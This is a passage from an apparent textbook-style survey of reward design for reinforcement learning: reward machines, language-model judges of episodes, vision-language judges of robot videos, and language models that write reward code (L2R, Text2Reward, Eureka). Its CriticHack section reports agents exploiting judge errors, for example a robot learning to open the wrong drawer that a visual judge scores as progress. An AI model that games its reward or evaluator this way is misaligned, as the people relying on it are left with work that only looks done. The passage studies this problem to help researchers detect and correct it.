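A reward that depends only on the robot's position cannot express a command to go to the coffee machine and then the office. The robot should earn a reward for arriving at the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine, but its position is the same either way, so the reward function must also keep track of where the robot has been.

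Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018) supplied one in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. A reward machine is a small diagram of stages, with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. The coffee task needs two stages and an end:

```
stage 0 (no coffee yet):  at coffee machine → stage 1, reward 0
                          anything else     → stage 0, reward 0

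stage 1 (has coffee):     at office         → end,     reward 1
                          anything else     → stage 1, reward 0
```

If the robot visits the office, the coffee machine and the office again, it earns 0, 0 and 1. To forbid breaking a vase on the way, the designer adds a rule to both stages that ends the episode with a reward of 0 if the vase breaks. This resembles the staged reward for stacking cubes, except that the current stage records what has already happened and doesn't have to be visible in the scene.

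The agent takes the stage as an input alongside the state, so it can behave differently with and without coffee. The learning algorithm can also use the diagram, which an ordinary agent isn't given. If the robot wanders into the office before it has any coffee, it earns nothing, but under the rules the same step would have earned 1 in stage 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore keep separate Q estimates for each stage and update all of them after every step. The robot can then learn the way to the office before it first finds the coffee machine, much as hindsight replay lets an agent learn about a goal it was not pursuing.

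Programs can automatically translate LTL and several other formal languages into reward machines, and in principle they can also translate restricted forms of English. Defining the reward this way requires no demonstrations, but someone has to write a correct formula, and a small mistake can change the task. For example, "eventually coffee and eventually office" also accepts a robot that visits the office before getting coffee. Someone must also write or train the detectors that report when the robot is at the coffee machine or has broken the vase. If the vase detector misses a breakage, the robot can still earn its reward.

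Translating English commands into logical formulas automatically would save users from having to learn the logic, and researchers have tried it with several kinds of training data. One parser learned from sentences paired with recorded executions, so nobody had to write the formulas, but it relied on a planner already trained to carry them out. *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators* (2023) shows that the target languages remained small. Its version of Cleanup World, the home with movable objects, has 39 possible formulas, built from four structures and six basic statements, and a pick-and-place task has only five formulas.

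The translator for the home needs descriptions of either the 39 complete formulas or the ten parts. Describing the ten parts is less work in total, but describing an abstract structure may require someone who knows linear temporal logic (LTL). Even the simpler descriptions contained errors, including one in which the annotator gave the wrong colour for an object.

### What happens in a kitchen

The chair-moving agent could not follow "put the cup in the sink" without more design work and training, because it has no symbols for a cup or a sink to link the words to. The designer would first have to add the objects and predicates, give the robot a way to detect them, and write a template if the existing ones didn't fit. Only then could new demonstrations connect the words to the symbols. *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* states the underlying assumption that the full set of possible reward functions is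 known in advance.

A reward machine would need the same detectors and a new formula. A network trained on pictures of houses would need kitchen pictures with instructions, and the Montezuma network would need descriptions of play in a game with the new controls. Li, Klassen and colleagues write that connecting language to an environment has required either manual design or massive datasets, both of which their Ground-Compose-Reinforce system aims to avoid. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (2024) describes how even SayCan, a well-known robot system from 2022, mapped commands to a list of skills that people had written by hand.

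The task was difficult partly because the agents began with no knowledge of English. MacGlashan and colleagues chose this to reduce the designer's work, and they suggested that a dictionary could let an agent apply what it learned about one word to its synonyms. An agent that knew "take" could then also handle "carry". Pretrained language models later supplied far more of this knowledge than a dictionary could. But a robot that knows people drink from cups would still need some way to observe whether a cup is in the sink.

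## GPT-3 as a yes-or-no judge of behaviour

A pretrained language model already has the knowledge of English that the chair-moving agents lacked. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used that knowledge in place of a reward function. They described each episode in words to GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, and asked whether the agent had behaved as its user wanted. The agent received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. This worked well in three small games whose episodes are easy to put into words. Later models evaluate video of robots instead, and tests in 2026 found that they still make many mistakes, which a robot can learn to exploit.

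### From an episode to a 1 or a 0

Before training, the user names an objective or gives a few examples of good and bad behaviour. After an episode, a program written for that task turns what happened into text. The prompt to GPT-3 combines a description of the task, the user's objective or examples, the text of the episode, and a yes-or-no question. A second program looks for "Yes" or "No" in the answer and converts it to 1 or 0. If it finds neither, training skips the episode. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use the number as its reward.

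Kwon and colleagues illustrate this with a negotiation in which the agent, Alice, divides books, hats and balls with a partner called Bob. The user wants Alice to be a versatile negotiator. Slightly reworded, the prompt is:

```
TASK      Alice and Bob are dividing some books, hats and balls.

In one example of a negotiation, Alice asks for a book and a hat, and Bob asks for a hat. Alice then asks for a book and a ball, and they agree. Alice gets 4 points and Bob gets 5. The example asks whether Alice was versatile, and the answer is yes, because her proposals were different.

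In one episode, Alice asks for a book and a hat, and Bob asks for a hat. Alice repeats her request, and they agree. They each get 5 points.

QUESTION  Was Alice versatile?
```

The answer is "No", so the reward is 0. Alice made the same proposal twice.

### Three games

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The agent played the second player and had to learn which offers its user would reject. Kwon and colleagues invented five users. One rejected anything below 30% of the money and another anything below 60%. Two more rejected unfair offers, one if they were below $10 and the other if they were below $100. The fifth rejected everything except an even split. The prompt contained either ten labelled decisions or one labelled decision with a short explanation.

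The matrix games were four classics of game theory, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, in which two players each choose between two actions. The agent picked one of the four joint outcomes. The prompt contained no examples and only named an objective:

- the highest total reward
- equal rewards
- the best result for the worse-off player
- Pareto-optimality, which means that neither player could gain without the other losing

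Negotiation was the longest task, with up to 100 steps per episode. Alice had to learn one of four styles. A versatile Alice never repeats a proposal, a stubborn one keeps repeating the same proposal, a competitive one gets more points than Bob, and a push-over gets fewer. The prompt contained three negotiations, each with a yes-or-no answer and a short explanation.

For comparison, Kwon and colleagues trained a neural network on the same labelled examples and used its predictions as the reward. The matrix games had no examples, so there the comparison was GPT-3 without the objective in its prompt. These are the averages over all objectives:

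| Task | Correct verdicts (GPT-3 / comparison) | Agent's accuracy (GPT-3 / comparison) | Agent's accuracy with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 91% / 67% | 90% / 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 61% / 19% | 88% / 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | 90% / 50% | 80% / 33% | 84% |

In the matrix games, the agents did better than the GPT-3 answers they learned from, because an agent needs to find only one correct outcome, whereas an answer from GPT-3 scored zero if it included any wrong one. Accuracy fell for most objectives when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the outcomes. They suspect that GPT-3's training data included the standard versions of these games.

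A yes-or-no verdict also leaves out how good an outcome is. In the paper's version of Chicken, both players get 2 in one outcome and 0 in another. The players are treated equally in both cases, so an agent rewarded for equality could settle on the outcome in which nobody gets anything.

### How much the explanations gave away

With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3 and the neural network did about equally well. With one example and an explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate and the network got much worse. But the explanation in the published prompt contained the limit that the judge was supposed to infer. It read that the player was offered $0.22, which is less than $3, and $3 is exactly 30% of the $10 being split. The network received only the offer and its label, and no learner could tell from one rejected offer of 2% whether the limit was 30% or 60%. When Kwon and colleagues removed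 the explanations, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32% on average. The single-example test therefore shows mainly that GPT-3 could apply a rule it had been given.

The explanations also affected accuracy in the negotiation. For the stubborn style, 97% of GPT-3's verdicts were correct with the original prompt. Accuracy fell to 91% when Kwon and colleagues replaced "stubborn" with synonyms such as "headstrong" and "froward", to 93% when they used different example negotiations, and to 79% when they varied the explanations or left them out.

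Learning from an explanation is still an advantage, because people can give one in a few seconds, whereas the network needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3's accuracy.

### Ten users choose a style

In a pilot study, ten people chose how they wanted Alice to negotiate. Some picked one of the four styles without knowing how the researchers had defined it, and others made up their own, such as "polite", "considerate" or "ambitious". Each person chose three negotiations from a list of ten, answered whether Alice had shown the style, and explained why. Kwon and colleagues trained one agent with these answers in GPT-3's prompt and a second with every yes and no swapped. The participants then watched both agents in ten new negotiations and rated how well each agent fitted the style, from 1 to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56.

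The prompt clearly controlled the agent's behaviour, even for styles that nobody had defined. But the comparison was with an agent trained to do the opposite, which is easy to beat. The users didn't rate an agent trained without any style, so the study cannot show how much of the 3.72 rating came from GPT-3's verdicts.

### One number at the end of an episode

A reward of 1 or 0 after the last step is sparse, and an untrained agent that never succeeds learns nothing from it. Two of the three games avoid this problem because each episode is a single decision. In the negotiation, Alice had already learned from records of people negotiating, so some of her first episodes could get a yes from GPT-3.

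A fairly accurate judge can still give an agent too little reward to learn from. For the versatile style, about 70% of the correct answers were no, and the neural network answered no 96% of the time. This made it about as accurate as GPT-3, but the agent trained on its answers did much worse because it hardly ever received a reward. Kwon and colleagues suggest using the probability that GPT-3 assigns to each answer as a finer-grained reward, which would help separate near misses from clear failures, although the agent would still receive it only at the end of an episode.

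Each verdict also requires a call to the model. An agent that trains for 3 million steps in episodes of 200 steps needs 15,000 verdicts, one per episode, and a search over reward functions would need that many for every candidate. To save calls, Kwon and colleagues collected the verdicts for the Ultimatum and matrix games in advance, so GPT-3 judged new behaviour during training only in the negotiation task.

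Finally, the judge depends on the text it receives. Alice and Bob can only propose, insist, agree, disagree or end the negotiation, so a user who asked for a polite Alice could get only the politeness that those moves can show. On a robot, the program that writes the description would have to detect whether the cup is in the sink, just as the older systems did. If it reports that a cup on the edge is "in the sink", even a perfect judge will reward the wrong behaviour.

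### A verdict or a program that produces one

To measure accuracy, Kwon and colleagues had to write an exact rule for each style, and such rules can serve as rewards themselves:

```
competitive:  reward = 1 if alice_points > bob_points else 0
versatile:    reward = 1 if no proposal appears twice else 0
```

A language model could write these lines once, from the user's description, and the agent could then train without calling the model again. The same rule would apply to every episode, and the user could read and correct it. When GPT-3 gives the verdict itself, nobody can inspect the rule, and the model may apply it differently from one negotiation to the next.

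The program needs variables such as `alice_points`, so it works only for things that the environment measures. A verdict from the model is more useful for a style like "considerate", which people recognize but would struggle to define. A coded test takes less compute and is easier to check, but both kinds of reward are equally sparse and give the agent no credit for partial progress.

### Rewarding goals that the model suggests

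A language model can also propose what an agent should try next. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, built a system called ELLM for agents that explore before anyone gives them a task. At each step, the language model receives a description of the agent's surroundings and suggests goals, such as chopping a nearby tree. A captioning program describes what the agent has just done. A second, smaller language model turns the caption and each goal into lists of numbers, and the system measures how similar they are:

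```
reward = highest similarity between the caption and any suggested goal,
         if it is above a threshold; otherwise 0
```

Each goal earns a reward only once per episode, which prevents the agent from chopping trees repeatedly to collect more reward. Du and colleagues found this restriction essential. The agent can earn several rewards in an episode, so it gets more guidance than Alice did, but it still gets no reward for partial progress towards a goal.

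ELLM was tested in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, with many useless actions added, such as eating a zombie. The agent unlocked about six achievements per episode. Methods that reward only novelty unlocked fewer than three, and an agent with an exact list of sensible goals unlocked about nine. The useless actions favoured ELLM somewhat, since common sense helps most when most possible actions make no sense.

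About 65% of the suggested goals were sensible and achievable, but 32% of the goals that earned a reward went against common sense. The suggestions never included making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent had no incentive to learn how. In most experiments, the captions came directly from the game and were always correct. With a captioner trained on human descriptions, the system often rewarded achievements that the agent had not unlocked. Performance dropped but remained fairly good.

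### Judges that watch the robot

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so they don't need a hand-written description. Given a recording and the instruction, they can judge whether the robot carried it out. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an open judge of this kind, lists several predecessors, including one that judges success by answering a question about a video.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recorded episodes from 14 types of robot, and none did well on all tasks. They also trained two judges of their own. Most robot recordings show successes, so they created failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or cutting the video off early. Changing the instruction is roughly hindsight replay in reverse, since it turns a success into a failure. The two judges ranked first and fourth of the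 22. On a real robot, rewards from the larger judge produced a better policy than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards given by people worked better still.

For their simulated experiments, they trained one judge to answer whether an episode had succeeded and another to rate progress from 1 to 5. Robots learned much more slowly from the yes-or-no judge. The simulator's own yes-or-no reward worked well, so the problem was probably the learned judge's errors and not the yes-or-no format. The robots had already learned from demonstrations, so they succeeded often enough for a yes-or-no reward to be useful.

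*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, and the larger of Lee and colleagues' two models scored 0.62. Specialized judges generally did worse than most general-purpose models, probably because they had learned the peculiarities of their own training data.

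The judges did well when success depended on which object had moved, but poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and found that when a case was unclear, it tended to answer that the robot had succeeded. More reasoning did not correct this. Cropping the video to the important area raised the best score by about two percentage points. Models newer than Gemini 3 Flash, which dates from 2025, may do better, but the assembly results suggest that part of the problem is that the camera shows little of the contact.

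*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes judges that give the same recording contradictory rewards when someone paraphrases the instruction.

### Training against the judge's mistakes

An accuracy score measures how a judge handles a fixed set of recordings. During training, the agent looks for whatever earns a reward, including the judge's mistakes. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, studied this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At the start, it opened the middle drawer in 17% of attempts and only the upper one in 14%. They trained it further with several rewards, including two visual judges, Robometer and Lee and colleagues' RoboReward-8B, and measured the changes in percentage points:

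| Reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own success test | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A designer who watched only the success rate would have seen it rise under both judges. Robometer also looked accurate beforehand, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failure involved the wrong drawer, that figure was only 54%. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize.

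The cause is that training shifts the robot towards whatever scores better than its usual attempts. Under a common form of training that keeps the new policy close to the old one, the best policy multiplies the old probability of each outcome by exp(reward/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. Suppose that the judge gives 0.6 for opening either drawer and 0.1 for anything else, and β is 0.5:

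| Outcome | Before training | After training with this judge | After training with a judge that gives the wrong drawer 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 30% | 36% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 25% | 11% |
| Anything else | 69% | 45% | 53% |

The first judge never ranks the wrong drawer above the right one, but training still makes both outcomes more common because they replace attempts that score badly.

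A strict yes-or-no verdict would not have fixed this. The Robometer paper recommends ending an episode as soon as the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related experiment on the same task, that rule accepted 89% of the attempts that opened the wrong drawer but only 73% of the real successes.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials with policies trained in simulation on Robometer's reward, and the arm opened the wrong drawer in 24% of them, compared with 8% before that training. With policies trained on the simulator's success test, it opened the wrong drawer in 10% of trials. That test is a short rule requiring the middle drawer to be open by at least 54 mm, which the simulator can check because it measures the position of every drawer.

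Luo and colleagues also repaired the visual reward. They redrew each frame with any object not named in the instruction moved back to its original position, then had Robometer score the new frames, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's test. The repair works only if a program can redraw the scene, and it corrects only the mistake of rewarding the robot for moving the wrong object.

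## A language model that fills in a fixed reward formula for a robot

A language model can also set up the reward once, before the robot moves, instead of judging every episode as GPT-3 had to. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, L2R, from Google DeepMind. The researchers wrote a list of reward terms, and the language model chooses which terms to use and sets their targets. A controller then finds movements that earn a high reward. L2R could handle about 90% of its 17 simulated tasks. When another team adapted it to train policies by reinforcement learning, it worked on only two of that team's tasks.

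### From a sentence to a formula

Every L2R reward has the same form:

```
reward = −[ w₁·(value₁ − target₁)² + w₂·(value₂ − target₂)² + … ]
```

The simulator measures each value. For a four-legged robot, the values include the height, tilt, heading and speed of the torso and the position of each foot. For a robot hand, they include the distance between two objects, the height of an object and how far a drawer is open. The reward is 0 when every value matches its target and negative otherwise.

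Yu and colleagues chose default weights that give the terms about the same magnitude. They write that the language model adjusts both targets and weights, but according to their appendix it can change a weight only by setting it to zero, which switches the term off.

L2R uses GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, in two steps. In the first step, GPT-4 describes the motion by filling in a template, which has blanks for things like the angle of the torso and the height of each foot. In the second, it turns the description into code that calls functions the researchers wrote, and each function sets the targets of some terms. This is what happens to the instruction "Make robot dog stand up on two feet":

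| Description | Code | Reward term, with its default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Torso pitched up by 90° | `set_torso_rewards(pitch=90°)` | −0.6·(pitch − 1.57)², in radians |
| Torso 0.7 m high | `set_torso_rewards(height=0.7)` | −1.0·(height − 0.7)² |
| Both front feet 0.7 m high | `set_feet_pos_rewards(…, height=0.7)` for each foot | −2·(foot height − 0.7)² for each foot |
| (no mention of the back feet) | `set_feet_pos_rewards(…, height=0.0)` for each foot | −2·(foot height)² for each foot |

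GPT-4 added the targets for the back feet in the second step. It didn't have to work out the robot's size, because the full prompt gives the height of the torso as about 0.3 m on four feet and 0.65 m on two.

The description step matters most when an instruction leaves something out. When GPT-4 wrote the code directly from "Turn on the faucet", one of its programs rewarded only the faucet being open, so the reward stayed the same until the hand happened to turn the handle. With the description step, the code also rewarded the palm for being close to the handle. But much of the credit for this belongs to the researchers, because the first line of their template for the hand prompts for the object the palm should move close to.

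Yu and colleagues had to write a new template for each type of robot. For the robot dog, they also wrote 12 rules for the description prompt and 7 for the code prompt. Results got worse when they removed all the rules except those about the format of the answer.

### A controller that keeps replanning

L2R uses model predictive control instead of training a policy. At each step, the controller uses a physics simulator called MuJoCo to look for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward over a short period. The robot carries out the first action, and the controller plans again from the new state.

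The user doesn't have to wait for a training run, so they can watch the robot and correct it straight away. In one demonstration, the user got the robot dog to stand up and then asked for a moonwalk. GPT-4's first attempt was wrong, so the user explained that the robot should walk backwards while its feet swing as if it were going forwards, and GPT-4 changed the targets.

### Seventeen tasks and a real arm

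Nine of the tasks were for a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints. These tasks included facing the sunrise, rolling over and standing on two feet. The other eight were for a simulated arm and human-like hand with 27 joints in total, and included lifting two objects at once, flipping an object and opening a drawer. For each task, L2R wrote ten reward programs, and Yu and colleagues ran each program 50 times.

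The baseline for L2R was Code as Policies, in which the language model writes a program that calls ready-made skills. The dog's skills were turning to a heading, walking and moving its joints to given angles. The hand could move to a position, open and close. L2R could reliably do 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for the baseline. These are shares of tasks, not of attempts, and the main comparison let each system write several programs and keep the best one, so the 90% is not the chance that a single instruction works.

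The baseline did well when its ready-made skills fitted the task, such as touching an object, and usually failed otherwise. Its score therefore depended on its set of skills, which the L2R researchers chose. A skill for turning handles would presumably have helped with the faucet, but somebody would have had to program it. L2R can instead combine a few general terms into many movements.

Most of L2R's failures came from the reward code. When the reward was suitable, the controller succeeded almost every time on most tasks, though it was less consistent at making the robot dog stand on two feet and placing a banana upright.

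On a real robot arm, L2R picked up an apple in 7 of 10 trials and a Rubik's cube in 7 of 10, and opened a drawer in 8 of 10. A camera system located the objects and copied their positions into the simulator, where the controller planned the arm's movements. The trials did not include the baseline, so they show only that the method can work outside a simulation.

For the real arm, the researchers also wrote a reward term by hand that penalizes high speeds, because the controller sometimes found movements in simulation that were too fast for real hardware. The same term rewards the gripper for being open when it is away from an object and closed when it is near one. The language model had no way to add such conditions to the formula.

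### The formula stays the same while its value changes

Xie and colleagues, who built Text2Reward, call L2R's rewards "constant", meaning that the formula is fixed. Take the dog that has to stand up, and suppose for simplicity that foot positions are heights above the ground. On four feet, with its torso level and 0.3 m high, it earns

```
−[0.6·1.57² + 1.0·0.4² + 2·0.7² + 2·0.7²]  ≈  −3.6
```

When it is halfway to every target, the same formula gives −0.9, and when it is upright it gives 0. The terms, weights and targets never change along the way. (Stepping motions are a partial exception, since the target for a foot can go up and down in a regular rhythm.)

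A fixed formula cannot express a task whose later steps undo earlier ones. In another demonstration, the simulated hand put an apple in a drawer, and the user gave four separate instructions:

| Instruction | Targets |
|---|---|
| Open the drawer | Palm at the handle, drawer open |
| Put the apple inside | Palm at the apple, apple at the centre of the drawer, drawer open |
| Release the apple and move the hand away | Palm at its resting position |
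| Close the drawer | Palm at the handle, drawer closed |

GPT-4 wrote a new formula each time, and the user decided when to move on. A staged reward would use if-else conditions to switch between formulas. Adding the four formulas together would not work, because one term would penalize a closed drawer and another an open one. If q is the position of the drawer, from 0 for closed to 1 for open, the sum of (q − 1)² and q² is smallest at q = 0.5, so the robot would do best by leaving the drawer half open. Yu and colleagues list the lack of rewards that change over time as a limitation of L2R.

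In the second version of their paper, Xie and colleagues describe earlier work as writing "sparse reward codes", which doesn't fit L2R because its distance terms give an informative number at every step. In the third version, they add a category for "unshaped dense rewards with a constant function across timesteps", which fits L2R better.

But "unshaped" is also disputable. Turning on a faucet doesn't require the palm to be anywhere in particular, so the reward term for moving it to the handle is shaping in the older sense of reward added to guide learning. Xie and colleagues use the word for rewards that can take a different form at each step. "Constant" is imprecise too, because a staged reward is also a single program that runs unchanged at every step. In practice, every chosen term in L2R counts all the time, while some terms in a staged reward count only in certain situations.

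### Why a planner may not need stages

For "Lift the apple", L2R's reward has one term for the distance between gripper and apple and another for the apple's height. At first, no short plan can raise the apple, so the plans differ only in how close they bring the gripper. Once the gripper is there, the first term can hardly improve, and simulation reveals which movements raise the apple. The robot approaches before it lifts because of the physics, not because a condition in the reward sets that order.

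The algorithms that Xie and colleagues used learn a policy by trial and error and choose actions without a physics model, so the robot has to discover by chance that a certain grip makes lifting possible. Its early attempts may knock the object away, and a distance term then penalizes them. Some of the box-pushing robots in the study by Andrychowicz and colleagues learned to leave the box alone for this reason. A staged reward can give a bonus as soon as the robot gets a grip, so the robot can learn that gripping is useful before it has lifted anything.

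However, the planner needs a good physics model and the positions of all the objects for as long as the robot is working. Xie and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly because building such a model takes a lot of expert work. A policy trained with reinforcement learning also needs a simulator while it learns, but it can run without one afterwards.

This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it directly. A direct test would give the same reward to a planner and to a learning algorithm on the same task.

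### Two tests by a rival team

Xie and colleagues adapted L2R's prompt to reinforcement learning and trained policies on the resulting rewards in ManiSkill2, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The adapted version worked on only two of the tasks, where it did about as well as their own system when given no example rewards.

The failures may have less to do with the fixed formula than with how L2R represents objects. It treats each one as a single point, which is enough for an apple, but to handle an office chair the robot needs to know how far its grippers are from the nearest part of the surface. ManiSkill2 represents such surfaces as clouds of points, which L2R's functions could not use.

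Xie and colleagues ran a test that avoids this problem. They deleted the if-else conditions from expert-written rewards, which do use the surface points, and left plain sums. The flattened rewards did about as well as the originals on lifting a cube, moving one and turning a faucet. They failed on three harder tasks, almost certainly opening a cabinet door, opening a cabinet drawer and pushing a chair, since those are the other three for which the paper prints an expert reward.

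The expert code may explain why the easier tasks still worked. The faucet reward has almost no stages to lose, since it adds up terms for the distance to the handle and the remaining angle to turn, and gives 10 on success. The reward for lifting a cube counts height only while the gripper holds the cube, but the cube will rarely rise any other way.

Both tests come from the team behind a competing system, and the way they tuned the learning algorithm favoured the staged rewards. They chose the settings that worked best for the expert rewards, then used them for all the other rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, different settings changed the ranking of the rewards almost completely, so the flattened rewards might have done better with settings tuned for them.

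### Pushing a chair with and without conditions

In Push Chair, a robot with two arms has to push a swivel chair to a marked place without knocking it over. The expert reward that Xie and colleagues print has three terms that always count:

```
base = closeness − 0.2·tilt − 0.000001·effort

closeness = −d − ln(d), with ln(d) kept between −10 and 0
```

Here d is the average distance in metres from four points on the grippers to the chair, tilt is the chair's angle from upright in radians, and effort is the size of the robot's action. The rest depends on the situation:

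```
if the chair leans 36° or more:
    reward = base − 5
else if d is 0.1 m or more:
    reward = base − 10
else if the chair is more than 0.15 m from the target:
    reward = base − 8 + 2·progress − 2·(distance to target)
else:
    reward = base − 6 + 2·exp(−10·speed), and 2 more if the chair is almost still
```

Progress is 1 − exp(−speed towards the target), but never less than −1. The robot therefore has to reach the chair, push it, and then hold it still. The code contains about twenty numbers chosen by hand, including the distances at which one stage ends and the next begins.

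These are the rewards per step in four situations. In the last three, the grippers are on average 5 cm from the chair.

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Grippers 1 m from an upright chair | −11.0 |
| Pushing the chair towards the target at 0.5 m/s, from 1 m away | −6.3 |
| Chair upright and still at the target | 0.9 |
| Chair lying on its side | −2.4 |

As printed, the reward gives the robot more per step when the chair is lying on its side than when the robot is pushing it correctly, because the stage number is −5 for a fallen chair and −8 for pushing. This may be a mistake. Finishing the task still earns the most, much as completing the trip did in the driving rewards that scored a crash above staying parked.

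Xie and colleagues don't print the flattened version, but removing the conditions and keeping the terms gives something like

```
reward = base + 2·progress − 2·(distance to target) + 2·exp(−10·speed)
```

The stage numbers no longer matter, because the same constant at every step doesn't favour any action. The terms for moving the chair and for keeping it still now count at the same time, and they conflict. Together they give 2.0 when the chair is at rest and 0.8 when it moves towards the target at 0.5 m/s. No speed gives more than 2.0, so every push lowers the reward at first.

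The distance term makes up for this only later. If the chair starts 1 m away and moves at 0.5 m/s, pushing it takes about 2.2 seconds to earn more total reward than leaving it alone. A controller that simulates three seconds ahead would therefore choose to push, but one that simulates only one second would not. A robot that learns by trial and error would have to keep pushing in the right direction long enough to discover the benefit, even though its first clumsy pushes would all reduce its reward.

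Removing the conditions also weakens the protection against the chair falling over. A chair on its side now reduces the reward by only 0.31 per step, the same as moving the chair 16 cm further from the target. A robot that tips the chair over towards the target might lose almost no reward.

These calculations show why the flattened reward is hard to learn from, but they don't show that every fixed formula would fail. Xie and colleagues deleted the conditions without looking for better weights. Someone writing a plain sum from scratch would probably leave out the term for keeping still, or give it a much smaller weight. Results from their own system are some further evidence for using stages. On Push Chair, a plain sum written by GPT-4 failed and a staged reward succeeded, although the two also differed in other ways.

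Weighted sums are still common even when a language model is free to write any reward program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that they make up most of the reward programs in its 2026 comparison.

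## Language models that write whole reward programs

L2R could combine only reward terms that its researchers had written in advance. Two other systems from 2023, Text2Reward and Eureka, let the language model write the whole reward function as a Python program, including new terms and if-else conditions. This saves most of the work of drafting a reward and much of the work of tuning it. But an October 2026 comparison of such systems shows that they still need dozens of training runs per task and a task metric that people can trust.

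### Describing the robot's world in Python

A program can only use variables that exist, so Xie and colleagues begin Text2Reward's prompt with a description of the environment as a set of Python classes. For the cube tasks, a condensed version looks like this:

```
class Environment:   cubeA, cubeB, robot
class Robot:         gripper position, joint speeds, gripper openness (0 to 1)
                     check_grasp(object) → true or false
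class Object:        position, velocity
                     check_static() → true or false
```

Someone who knows the simulator has to write this description, but the same description works for many tasks. The prompt also lists the usual components of a manipulation reward, such as the distance from gripper to object and a penalty for large actions, and recommends stages written as nested if-else statements.

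GPT-4 then writes the reward function. Text2Reward runs the code and returns any error message to GPT-4 until the program runs without errors, which cut the share of programs that crash from about 10% to nearly zero. This step does not catch programs that run but reward the wrong thing.

The system can also give GPT-4 an example to follow. It finds the instruction most similar to the new one in a library of instructions with tested rewards, and adds that instruction's reward to the prompt. Xie and colleagues removed the expert reward for the task at hand from the library so that GPT-4 could not copy it.

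### Thirteen of seventeen tasks

On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on the generated rewards roughly matched or beat policies trained on expert rewards in both learning speed and success rate. GPT-4 also wrote rewards for six movements that had no expert reward, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. The researchers watched 100 attempts at each movement and judged 94 to 100 of them successful.

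The examples in the prompt explain part of this success. GPT-4 usually wrote clear stages when given an example, but without one it tended to add all the terms together, despite the advice about stages. It probably took some of its weights from the example too. On Pick Cube, where the robot moves a cube to a given point, GPT-4's reward beat the expert's with nearly the same form but different weights, and Xie and colleagues conclude that language models can also tune weights. But GPT-4's version gives 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp, the same numbers as the expert reward for Lift Cube, a closely related task. Its reward for Lift Cube gives 5 and 1, the expert's numbers for Pick Cube.

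Because the rewards are short programs, a designer can check them for mistakes before training. One published reward for opening a cabinet door, written without an example, gives 1 at every step when the handle is still, even if the door is shut. An expert would probably object to this line. Yet on this task, rewards written without an example did better than rewards written with one. The mistake may do little harm, because another term rewards opening the door, and an open door can be still too.

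### Two comments on a stacked cube

Text2Reward can also revise a reward after a person has watched the trained robot. In Stack Cube, the robot trained on the first draft kept holding cube A, so the person commented that it should release the cube, and GPT-4 changed the program. The retrained robot succeeded only some of the time, so the person asked for a "denser reward" to make it more stable, and GPT-4 changed the program again.

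These are the rewards per step under the three printed programs, assuming that the gripper stays close to the cube:

| Situation | First draft | After first comment | After second comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying A, just over 2.5 cm from its place on B | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Holding A in place, still moving | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Holding A in place, at rest | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| A released but wobbling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
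| A released and at rest on B | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The first revision raised the gain for releasing the cube from 2 to 5. But it also introduced a penalty of 3 for holding the cube in the right place, so the reward dropped from 2.9 to 0 just as the cube arrived and recovered only when it stopped moving. That drop may explain why the robot sometimes failed. The second revision removed the drop, and the reward now rises at every stage until the robot opens its gripper.

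Two rounds of human feedback could raise the success rate from zero to almost 100% for drafts that GPT-4 wrote with an example to follow. Drafts written without an example improved less. Xie and colleagues tested only three drafts of each kind. They argue that people with no knowledge of programming or reinforcement learning could give this feedback, but the researchers gave it themselves and used the technical phrase "denser reward," which most robot owners would not use.

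### Eureka turns the drafts into a search

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, replaced the person watching the robot with a task metric. Their system is a reward search like the earlier ones, except that a language model proposes the candidates:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the source code of the environment, without its reward, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. The system trains an agent on each program that runs and scores the agent on the task metric.
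3. It takes the program with the best score and lists how the value of each reward term, and the task metric, changed during training.
4. GPT-4 receives the program and this list, and writes 16 new versions.

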